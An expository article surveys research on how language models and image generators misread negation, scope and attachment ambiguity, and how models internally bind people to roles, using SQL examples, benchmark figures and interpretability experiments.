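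An image generator first converts the prompt into numbers with a *text encoder* and then draws from those numbers, so the "not" could get lost at either stage. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes a way to remove the forbidden thing from the encoded prompt, which raised one generator's accuracy on 107 negated prompts by up to 37%. An encoder that loses the "not" would explain the improvement, but removing the forbidden thing from the encoding should help whichever stage loses the word.

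Elfatairy and colleagues have more direct evidence, from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose encoder had been trained on negation. It scored 14.9% overall, against 14.5% for the original, and 44.3% against 44.1% on single negated statements. The two versions ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. *VSF* (2025) suggests that a better encoder may not be enough, because even if it encodes the negation correctly, the part of the model that draws the image may still add things strongly associated with the scene.

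### When a ban names the word

Language models often ignore negation too. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with "not" added. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both recent commercial models.

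These questions are strange, however, because few people want to know what is not the capital of Spain. A listener might reasonably decide that the "not" was a slip, and some of the repeated answers may come from charitably correcting the question, as people do with implausible sentences.

An explicit ban leaves less room for that excuse. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. It might have to complete "The capital of France is ___" without saying "Paris". Rana measured the probability of the forbidden word without the ban (P₀) and with it (P₁), and took 16 answers to each question under the ban. The chance of a violation rose with P₀ roughly as

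P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a word with a P₀ of 0.1 this gives about 6%, and for a P₀ of 0.9 about 39%.

In Rana's account, the question pulls the model towards the obvious answer and the ban pushes it away, but the ban also has to name the word, which can act as a cue. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's top answer broke the ban, against 13% of the cases where the model obeyed. This happened mostly with words that were already unlikely. Among failures where the word's probability before the ban (P₀) was below 0.2, the ban raised it by 0.41 on average.

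To see where this happens, Rana reran the prompts with the ban and replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from the run without the ban. A layer is one of the successive steps in which a model processes its input, and this model has 28. When the model had obeyed the ban, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in the last layers, so the ban had been lowering it there. When the model had disobeyed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so on average the ban had been raising it.

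The sample for this experiment overrepresented failures with initially unlikely words, which exaggerates the backfiring. In 40% of all failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not enough to prevent it, and in another 33% the ban had little effect. The model's attention to the forbidden word does not explain the failures, since it attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

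Rana recommends phrasing bans without the forbidden word, but didn't test this. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In the study, models used 194 Italian cards to play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't list them, and on 91.2% when it did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 72.2% with the list, and 97.4% when it could also reason before answering.

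So naming the forbidden words helped a great deal. The difference probably arises because a Taboo player has many other words to choose from, while Rana's model had to answer in one word and the ban ruled out the obvious one. A user who wants an agent to leave Sam off an email should still mention Sam.

### The same requirement in other words

A negative instruction can also be harder to follow than a positive one that asks for the same thing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short tasks with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They kept the task and the automatic checker fixed and changed only the wording of the length requirement. The table shows some of the wordings, as written for a length of eight words, and the share of answers with the correct length, averaged over eleven models and all four lengths.

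| Type of wording | Instruction | Correct length |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Direct negation | Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Complex negation | Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |
| Avoidance | Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Avoidance | Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |
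| Exclusion | Your answer should have no length other than eight words. | 36.9% |
| Exclusion | Use no word count except eight. | 18.7% |

The exclusion results come from a second run, in which the positive wording scored 49.2%. The models had no trouble with the double negative "Do not fail to", but this is weak evidence that they understood it, since a model that skipped those words would still read the positive instruction.

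All five annotators who read "Your answer should have no length other than eight words" took it to require exactly eight words, yet models scored 12 points lower with it than with the positive wording. The wording also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eleven with the positive wording and fifth with "Use no word count except".

A positive instruction can score almost as badly as a negated one. In a comparison of nine models, the plain positive wording scored 54.9%, and the worse of the two avoidance wordings in the table scored 33.8%. But a positive sentence that put the number last, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight", scored only 36.7%. Most of the drop with the avoidance wording could therefore come from an awkward sentence with the crucial number at the end, rather than from negation.

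Results for other requirements were mixed. When models had to produce data in a strict format, the avoidance wording did best (20.6%, against 13.1% for the positive wording), though nearly all the failures were formatting errors. When they had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance in six models fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 55.3% with direct negation and 44.3% with avoidance.

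In a slightly larger group of seven models, the share of answers that left out the keyword altogether rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with the avoidance wording. In many of these answers, the model seems to have missed the exception and read an instruction to avoid any number of uses except one as an instruction to avoid the word, which would be a genuine misreading.

### Misreading or failure to suppress?

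The unwanted lamp is harder to classify. The system has misread the prompt if it never connects "without" to "lamp". But it could also work out that the user wants no lamp and include one anyway, which is a failure to carry out the prompt, like that of the agent that means to save a file and clicks Delete.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models understand negation better than their answers show. The study gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores each model gave to a right and a wrong continuation. The right word scored higher for only 45% to 58% of negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of positive ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the relative scores in the right direction.

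Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur together, such as "amphibian" and "frog". When they disabled this attention from a suitable layer onwards, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and the other five models improved too. This suggests that the models had already processed the "not", since disabling attention should not have helped otherwise.

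But a shift in the right direction is a very lenient test of understanding. A model that preferred "frog" by 99 to 1 passes if that preference falls to 95 to 5. Even after the repair, the models got only 64% to 69% of the negated sentences right, when guessing between two words would give 50%. Any understanding that the later layers obscured was therefore far from complete.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside models and found that the processing that handles negation is still active when models fail, but weaker. For example, one part of Gemma 3 12B that retrieves the original answer normally gives about 37% of its attention to words like "Spain". Adding "not" cut this to 8.6% when the model went on to change its answer, and to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. Artificially strengthening the model's response to negation made it change more than 40% of the answers it had repeated.

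This supports the idea of weak suppression, but Yoon and colleagues don't think the models process negation the way people do. On common accounts, people first think of Madrid and then use it to work out what to exclude. The models instead suppress the original answer and promote one they favour from the same category, such as Paris. A model that does this gives a sensible answer about Spain without working out what the question excludes, but it is likely to go wrong when the answer it favours is the excluded one. Yoon and colleagues found that models were especially likely to repeat the excluded answer in such cases. Zhou and colleagues partly disagree, because in the two models they examined most closely, they found signs that the model represents the negated phrase itself, so that "not gas" promotes "solid".

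Detecting a forbidden thing in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model missed the "not", because a model probably has to keep track of the thing to avoid it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models, for instance, to describe an Arctic scene without mentioning a white bear. They could still detect the bear in the models' internal states when the answer obeyed the instruction. The signal was weaker than when the prompt asked for a bear, but much stronger than when the prompt didn't mention one.

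Cases where negation has no effect or the wrong effect are better evidence of misreading. In Rana's experiment, the ban hardly changed the forbidden word's probability in a third of failures and raised it in another quarter. It is hard to describe either result as a correct reading that was slightly too weak. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites Elkins and Chun's finding that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. Those figures can't show whether the models ignored the negation or inverted it without the endorsement rate for the same actions under positive wording.

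Errors with "not" therefore probably have at least two causes. The language models that researchers have examined internally usually register the word, but it has too little effect, so many of their errors are failures to suppress what the instruction excludes. The keyword results look more like misreading. The cause is unclear for image generators, because the benchmarks measure only what appears in the picture.

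When an agent breaks a stated prohibition, the fix depends on the cause. If the agent understood "do not copy Sam" but included Sam's address anyway, it might catch the mistake by checking its tool call against the instruction before sending. If it misread the instruction, it would miss the mistake on that check too, and would need to learn what the "not" excludes, much as researchers have trained robots to obey negated instructions.

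## Scope and attachment: how far a word reaches and what a phrase modifies

An agent can also take in every word of an instruction but apply one of them to too much or too little of it. Database questions show this error most clearly. A language model answers one by translating it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, so each reading of the question becomes a short program that anyone can run.

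Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, give the example "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", a kind of contract. Suppose a film company has this table of staff:

| name | job | contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | screenwriter | work-for-hire |
| Jorge | screenwriter | salaried |
| Kim | editor | work-for-hire |
| Leo | editor | salaried |
| Mara | producer | work-for-hire |

The phrase "on a work-for-hire" may restrict both groups, which linguists call *high attachment*:

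```
SELECT name FROM staff
WHERE (job = 'screenwriter' OR job = 'editor')
  AND contract = 'work-for-hire';
```

This query returns Ines and Kim. With *low attachment*, the phrase restricts only the editors:

```
SELECT name FROM staff
WHERE job = 'screenwriter'
   OR (job = 'editor' AND contract = 'work-for-hire');
```

Now the answer is Ines, Jorge and Kim. The two queries contain the same three conditions and differ only in their brackets. SQL applies AND before OR, so deleting the brackets from the first query turns it into the second, but English has no such rule. Both queries run without an error, and a user who gets two names back can't tell from the list that Jorge might have been on it.

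Scope can split a question in the same way. "What activities does each gym offer?" has a *distributive* reading, which takes the gyms one at a time, and a *collective* reading, which takes them together:

distributive = {(g, a) : gym g offers activity a}

collective = {a : every gym offers activity a}

The first gives a timetable for each gym. The second gives only what all the gyms have in common, which in the example database is yoga.

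### One reading at a time

AMBROSIA is a collection of 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 small databases, built so that different readings of a question give different results. Of these questions, 501 are ambiguous in scope and 362 in attachment. Saparina and Lapata call the other 414 vague. For example, if a question asks who issued a savings product, the answer could be the bank, the branch or both. Vague questions have only one grammatical structure, so they are closer to requests with missing information. For every question, people also wrote an unambiguous version of each reading.

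The main score is recall, the share of the correct queries that a model finds. Llama 3-70B, the best of six models on ambiguous questions, had a recall of nearly 92% on the unambiguous scope questions and 42% on the ambiguous ones. Telling the model that a question might be ambiguous and asking it to write a query for each reading made almost no difference.

Most of this drop comes from how the score is calculated rather than from a loss of understanding. An ambiguous scope question has two correct queries, so a model that always writes only one of them scores 50%. Llama 3-70B wrote both for at most 2.9% of the scope questions.

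The model also tended to pick the same kind of reading each time. Among questions for which it wrote at least one correct query, it chose the distributive reading in over 80% of cases and high attachment in over 97%. The attachment figure rests on less evidence because, by Saparina and Lapata's figures, the model wrote a correct query for no more than about a quarter of the ambiguous attachment questions. Its recall was only 22% to 24% even on unambiguous ones, which they attribute to the complicated queries and the variety of table layouts. The model may prefer high attachment partly because those queries are easier to write.

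These questions allow either answer, so a default like this is a misreading only if the model keeps to it when the wording rules it out. Llama 3-70B mostly avoids this mistake on scope. Half of the unambiguous scope questions spell out the collective reading, and the model's overall recall is nearly 92%, so it must have answered more than 80% of that half correctly. The attachment scores are too low to support a similar conclusion.

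### Newer models

Models newer than Llama 3 also tend to settle on one reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) reports that the much larger Qwen3-235B found every reading for only 18.3% of the ambiguous questions in AMBROSIA's test set, even though it was explicitly instructed to look for them. The paper then trains a model to lay out several readings.

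In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for several readings of 440 questions from the same benchmark, 131 of them ambiguous. The model found at least one correct answer for 79.7% of the questions and every correct answer for 59.0%. The unambiguous questions have only one correct answer, so the gap of about 91 questions comes entirely from the ambiguous ones. Sonnet 4.5 therefore found one correct reading but missed another for roughly 70% of the ambiguous questions.

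*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations about 1,141 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA. Each question came up once for each of its readings, which made 2,689 conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user had one reading in mind, answered questions about it and corrected wrong assumptions. Nobody told the models that the questions were ambiguous, and they almost never asked for clarification. They made about 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation. Only 36% to 38% of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

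That range is close to the best possible result for a model that never asks. A first answer can match only one reading, so such a model would average at most 1,141 clean conversations out of 2,689, or 42%. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 evidently interpreted the questions well enough to give a valid reading most of the time, but often not the one the user wanted. The test exaggerates how often this mismatch would happen in practice, because its simulated users want each reading equally often. If nearly everyone who types a question means the same thing by it, a model that defaults to that meaning will nearly always be right.

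Models may fail to request clarification because they don't detect that a question has more than one reading. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, measured how well models tell ambiguous AMBROSIA questions from unambiguous ones. Their score, the AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a random unambiguous one, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58% when asked directly. The highest score with any of the three models was 64%, from a method that generated possible clarifications, grouped them by meaning and weighed how likely each was. For database questions, the ability to recognise ambiguity that Su and Cardie found seems to be weak.

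### Do people have the same defaults?

How much harm a default does depends on how many users share it. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared the preferences of people and models for sentences that combine "every" with "a". The *surface* reading follows the order of the words, and the *inverse* reading reverses it:

| Sentence | Surface reading | Inverse reading |
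|---|---|---|
| Every child climbed a tree. | Each child climbed a tree, possibly a different one. | All the children climbed the same tree. |
| A child climbed every tree. | One child climbed all the trees. | Each tree had a child climb it, possibly a different one. |

The experiment put each sentence after a story that fitted one of its two readings and measured the sentence's surprisal in seven small models from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama families. Lower surprisal after one story counted as a preference for the reading that story fitted. The human judgments came from an earlier study in which people rated such sentences after similar stories.

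English speakers prefer the surface reading of both sentences, and more strongly for "A child climbed every tree". The models also preferred the surface reading of the first sentence type. For an English Llama model with 7 billion parameters, average surprisal was 3.1 after the surface story and 3.4 after the inverse one. For the second type, none of the seven models significantly preferred the surface reading in English, and four preferred the inverse one. Llama's average surprisal was 4.4 after the surface story and 4.0 after the inverse one.

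In both cases the models favoured the reading in which different children climb different trees, whether the sentence mentioned the children or the trees first, so one habit would explain both results. This resembles Llama 3-70B's preference for distributive readings of database questions, and would be another example of a prior-driven reading.

The evidence for this is thin, however, because the differences are small and surprisal also depends on how the stories are worded. In one sample item, the surface story contains the clause "Every child climbed a tree", and repetition alone makes a sentence less surprising. Fang and colleagues also asked a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, to state how probable each sentence was after its story. Its answers favored the surface reading in over 73% of English cases and 96.7% of Chinese ones. That is closer to how people read these sentences, since many linguists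 hold that Chinese allows only the surface reading.

The seven smaller models showed less sign of that difference between the languages. On Chinese sentences, their preferences were generally closer to those of English speakers learning Chinese than to those of native speakers. A default that suits English-speaking users may therefore suit Chinese-speaking users less well.

### A rule that depends on the whole scene

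Image generators have particular trouble with scope when a picture's layout determines which objects a rule covers. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked generators for scenes of three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders that obey a rule. People marked the objects in each picture, and a logic program checked them against the rule. This method could also help check what an agent does.

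One prompt says "Only objects that are red can be to the right of any object." In logical form, for any two different objects x and y:

right_of(x, y) → red(x)

In these scenes, no two objects are equally far right, so every object except the leftmost is to the right of something and has to be red. A scene with six objects must therefore have at least five red ones. This number isn't in the prompt, and checking any object against the rule requires looking at where the others are.

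OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 failed all five prompts built on this template, which varied the property and the direction, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image passed one. On rules about single objects, such as "No object is sphere", GPT-Image-2 succeeded 72% to 75% of the time and Gemini 91% to 98%. Five pictures per generator is a very small sample, but both generators also did worse on the wider group of conditional rules about related objects, where GPT-Image-2 succeeded 30% of the time and Gemini 53%.

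Some of these failures were not scope errors. A picture also failed if it had the wrong number of objects. Ignoring that requirement raised GPT-Image-2's success rate over all the single-rule prompts from 58% to 83%, but Gemini's only from 85% to 89%. Both generators ran at low-cost settings.

Drawing a correct picture shouldn't be hard, since a scene in which every object is red always satisfies the rule. The generators may have misread the prompt, or they may have read it correctly and not worked out what it implies. A misreading is plausible because "any" can be taken to mean "every", and on that reading only the rightmost object has to be red. But when Abraham and colleagues tried longer prompts that spelled out the scope, GPT-Image-2's overall success rate rose only from 58% to 61%, and the other generators' rates barely changed. If misread scope were the main problem across the benchmark,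 the longer prompts should have helped more. These overall results don't show what went wrong with this template.

### When to take the default and when to ask

Users who share an agent's default reading of a phrase have no reason to think about it, and those who don't may not notice the difference because the result looks just as good. Suppose a producer wants all the screenwriters, plus the editors on work-for-hire contracts, but the agent applies the contract condition to both groups and returns the names Ines and Kim. The producer may well believe that the company has only one screenwriter.

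The choice of attachment matters more when the agent acts on the list, and no fixed choice is safe for every instruction. High attachment selects only people that low attachment also selects. If an agent using high attachment is told to "delete the files of screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", it will at worst delete too little, and Jorge's file survives. But if it is told to delete all files *except* those of screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire, the same reading makes it delete Jorge's file.

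In a longer task, an agent's early reading of an ambiguous phrase also determines what it looks for next. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the model of the telescope the detective saw the suspect with?" An agent that thinks the detective used the telescope will search for the detective's equipment, and one that thinks the suspect was holding it will search for the suspect's belongings. Either agent can search without making a mistake, even if it has misread the question.

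An agent misreads a request if it takes the default reading when the wording or the facts rule it out. One question that Yin and colleagues used asks for "all horror films", followed by an instruction to "also list thriller films with a budget of 20 million". The second "list" ties the budget to the thrillers, so an agent that also limits the horror films by budget has misread the request. In "List directors and films over two hours long", only the films can be over two hours long, so an agent that uses high attachment, applying the length to both nouns, will find no directors.

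If both readings remain reasonable and lead to different results, the agent should consider asking. Suppose that q is the probability that the user means the other reading, L is the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c is the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c

If one user in twenty means the other reading and a question takes half a minute, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would waste more than ten minutes. Most mistaken lookups wouldn't, but deleting the wrong files easily could. Yin and colleagues similarly argue for asking more often, because missing an ambiguity means silently returning an answer that may be wrong, while a false alarm only adds one question.

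Simply telling a model to ask for clarification works badly. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to do so whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.89 to 0.34 per conversation. But it also asked more than 1.5 irrelevant questions on average, and the share of clean conversations halved to 17%. A prompt that they refined using past conversations did better. It left more wrong assumptions, at 0.68 per conversation, but 45% of conversations were clean.

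Yin and colleagues' system uses one prompt to produce the most likely reading of a question and another to produce a different reading. It then runs both queries and asks the user only if the results differ. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", it found two results if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs, so it offered the user that choice. By the same calculation as before, the system cut the share of ambiguous questions for which Sonnet 4.5 found one reading but missed another from about 70% to about 40%. It took around 40 seconds per question.

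Before deleting files on an ambiguous instruction, an agent can look up which files each reading would affect. If the lists match, it can go ahead without asking. A match today is less reassuring if the agent will carry out the request repeatedly. If Jorge weren't on the staff, both queries would return Ines and Kim, and a monthly report based on the wrong query would look right until the company hired a salaried screenwriter.

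## How models store who did what, and when they use it

When an agent emails the wrong colleague, the tool call doesn't show why. The model may never have worked out who forwards the replies, or it may have worked this out but not used it when writing the call. With open models, researchers can look for this information in the numbers the model computes before it answers, and can change those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

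### Why a list of words is not enough

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers. It revises these vectors layer by layer, and their values at any point are the model's *activations*. Attention gives each vector context by adding information from other tokens' vectors. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and can draw on different tokens.

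In most models that write text, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "Dana forwards the replies to Omar", the vector for "Omar" can include information about Dana and forwarding, but the vector for "Dana" can't contain anything about Omar.

The vectors have to record more than which things the text mentions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why with the sentence "cats chase dogs". If a model represented a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "dogs chase cats" would get exactly the same representation, because addition ignores order. One solution is to combine each word with its role before adding:

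sentence = Σ (word ⊗ role)

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. In a toy example, let Dana be 1 and Omar be 2, and let the doer role be [1, 0] and the recipient role be [0, 1]. When Dana forwards something to Omar, the sum is 1 × [1, 0] + 2 × [0, 1] = [1, 2]. When Omar forwards something to Dana, it is [2, 1]. Without the roles, both sums would be 3.

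McCoy and colleagues found that a slightly more general version of this formula closely approximates the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced a model's own vectors with ones computed from the formula, its behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a single role. For example, after a model had processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of describing the subject to that of describing the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

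### Binding vectors

An earlier experiment shows how a model can keep two similar facts apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to each name and each country, and that matching tags show which ones belong together:

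activations for "Alice" = Alice + b₁, activations for "France" = France + c₁

activations for "Bob" = Bob + b₂, activations for "Thailand" = Thailand + c₂

The tags b and c are *binding vectors*. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose tag is paired with hers.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers without any change to the text. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging over many texts, then added it to the activations for "France" and subtracted it from those for "Thailand". LLaMA 30B, an open model from 2023, now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second.

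Exchanging the tags on the names instead of the countries had the same effect. Exchanging both sets left accuracy at 97% and 99%, because the two changes cancelled out. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference, so the errors didn't come from general damage to the model. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the tags.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families. The vectors also worked across tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But the model solved one question-answering task in another way. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) argue that models combine several methods of retrieving a bound item. A model can look it up by the position of its group in the text,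 by the name in the same group, or through a pointer directly to the answer.

A tag that links Alice with France doesn't specify how they are linked. This is enough when the text contains only one relation, but an office agent may need to know both who drafted a contract and who approved it. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with several relations per person, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed later by a sentence saying that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The facts fit in a grid:

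| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues found a similar grid in the activations of two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They used a form of regression to find directions in the cities' activations that predict each city's row and column. The cities fall into separate cells when plotted along two such directions.

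To check that the model uses this grid, the researchers gave it one example of a relation and asked for another ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"). The right answer is Berlin. They then moved the activations for "Berlin" around the grid. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when these activations were in Berlin's cell and fell as the activations moved away from it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

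A model can also store the correct relation when it contradicts a stereotype. Dai and colleagues used texts in which the reader has to work out from where people live that the CEO is female and the nurse is male. From the activations for "female", they could tell which person the word described in 94% of these texts, compared with 95% of texts that fit the stereotype. The stereotype might still affect the model's answer.

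These experiments with cities and countries don't directly test reversed roles. Only the person can do the living in "a person lives in Berlin", so the model never has to determine which of the two is the doer. Dai and colleagues also didn't examine how a model assigns people and relations to cells. If a model puts Omar in the cell where Dana belongs, it could retrieve the contents of that cell correctly and still give the wrong name.

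### Two people on one token

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how much information about multiple people a single token can hold. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight fictional characters, with four sentences about each that implied a trait such as bravery or patience. They then trained a *probe* on the model's activations at the full stop ending each sentence. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a particular fact from a model's activations, and this one had to identify the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

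The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy, but it did much worse for most earlier characters. The model stored the current character's trait in what Bogdan and Lindsey call a *current-entity slot* and the previous character's trait in a *prior-entity slot*. "This character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" correspond to largely unrelated directions in the activations. The probe's overall accuracy was 29.7% when it could learn only one way of reading a trait and 47.0% when it could learn two.

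So when the model reads about Bob, its activations also record that Alice, who came just before him, is tall. To find out whether the model uses this copy, Bogdan and Lindsey used *patching*, which means replacing some activations from one run of a model with those from another. One of their experiments used short lists like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." It worked as follows:

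1. They ran the model on a second list, in which Alice was funny and Carol was tall, and saved its activations.
2. They ran it on the original list but replaced the activations for Alice's and Carol's sentences with the saved ones. These hold the two traits in the current-entity slot.
3. They had the model complete "The tall character is named". The original list calls for "Alice" and the second list for "Carol", so a shift towards "Carol" means that the replaced activations affect the answer.
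4. They repeated the test, but this time replaced the activations for Bob's and David's sentences. These hold the copies of Alice's and Carol's traits in the prior-entity slot.

Replacing Alice's and Carol's own activations shifted the answer towards Carol, while replacing Bob's and David's had no effect. The same happened when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall. For factual questions like these, the model used the information stored with the person, not the copy stored with the next person.

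The model does use the copy for other tasks. When the question was "Who came after Alice?", changing the prior-entity information in the following sentences changed the answer. It also affected whether the model reported that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. A probe would find Alice's trait in Bob's sentence whatever the question, but whether the model can use it depends on the question.

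### When two people share an object

Most texts give the model a separate place to store each fact, so it can manage without the copy. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that don't:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

The vectors for "Alice prepares" can't use information from "food", because that word comes later. The model can therefore first record what Alice prepares at "food" or the full stop after it, and it has to record what Bob consumes there too. Because this is a neutral pair, a prior about the usual event can't explain an error.

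The test consisted of 100 such texts with four questions each, for example what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. The researchers wrote the beginning of each answer, and the model had to supply the object as its next word, so it had no room to reason first.

Two control conditions stated the same facts in ways that separate them. One gave each fact its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), and most models got nearly everything right. The other put the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model could store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". Models did substantially better with this version than with the original, even though it uses the passive, which usually makes roles harder to follow.

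On the original sentences, Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two commercial models from late 2025, succeeded most consistently.

A score of 75% would look like a partial success, but a model can reach it without ever storing both facts about an object. Suppose it records only the nearer fact each time, that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It then answers both questions about consuming correctly and has to guess on the two about preparing:

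½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

To show that it can store both facts, a model has to score clearly above 75%.

Nobody has established how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey could test the commercial models' answers but not their activations. They suggest that these models may store each combination of person and action as a unit, make better use of separate slots, or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens, such as "food" and the full stop.

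They also point out that a model that reasons in writing often restates the sentence as several simple ones, which avoids the problem. An agent that plans before acting may therefore read "Dana drafts and Omar reviews the contract" correctly, even if the underlying model would misread it when answering immediately. The mistake is most likely when an agent writes its tool call without planning first. A user can also avoid it by naming the contract twice.

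### Roles in the sentence as a whole

The sentence about food and drinks is an unusual one, and most sentences give a model an easier way to store who did what. Denning and colleagues studied simpler sentences and asked how much the roles influence a model's representation of the sentence as a whole. Starting from sentences like "The lawyer saved the author", they compared two kinds of change:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning but changes the grammar.
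- "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but reverses the roles.

If roles mattered most, the passive version should be closer to the original than the reversed one. Denning and colleagues measured similarity by comparing a model's activations for the final full stop or, in BERT, for a special token at the start that can draw on the whole sentence. Across 94 sets of sentences, in all four models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one with the same meaning. When 117 people rated the similarity of such sentences, they judged the passive one closer.

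Two sentences can have similar activations overall and still differ in the few numbers that record the roles, so this doesn't mean that the models had confused the lawyer with the author. Denning and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to find any such difference, using 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another. The sentences had twelve different structures, so no single trick, such as looking for the word "by", would work on all of them. Each classifier had to decide whether two sentences had the same doer, and the tests used structures it had not seen in training.

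With the models' activations, accuracy was mostly below 60% (guessing gives 50%). Attention patterns gave much better results. A classifier using the weights from one attention head in BERT reached 79%, and it did about as well when the two sentences had very different structures. In this head, the verb attended more to the doer than to the undergoer, usually regardless of their positions in the sentence. Lee and colleagues found something similar in the smallest GPT-2, whose attention distinguished the roles even though its predictions did not.

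The contrast may arise partly because Denning and colleagues mainly used the activations of one token per sentence, whereas Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors on the names and countries themselves. A model could store the roles there and retrieve them when needed, without collecting them in a single token. Denning and colleagues also tested attention heads only in BERT. All four of their models are small and old, and none was trained to follow instructions. Their results show that roles need not dominate a model's representation of a sentence, but they don't show how often a current agent would get roles wrong.

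A part of a model that responds to roles does not necessarily improve the model's performance. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports on very small models, with at most 57 million parameters, in which some units respond selectively to the doer. Switching these units off made the smaller models perform worse but the larger ones perform better.

### Readable but not used

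Probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. A successful probe may be detecting information the model doesn't use, like Alice's trait in Bob's sentence. The better test is to remove or change that information and see whether the model's answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of this kind by Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the model's task.

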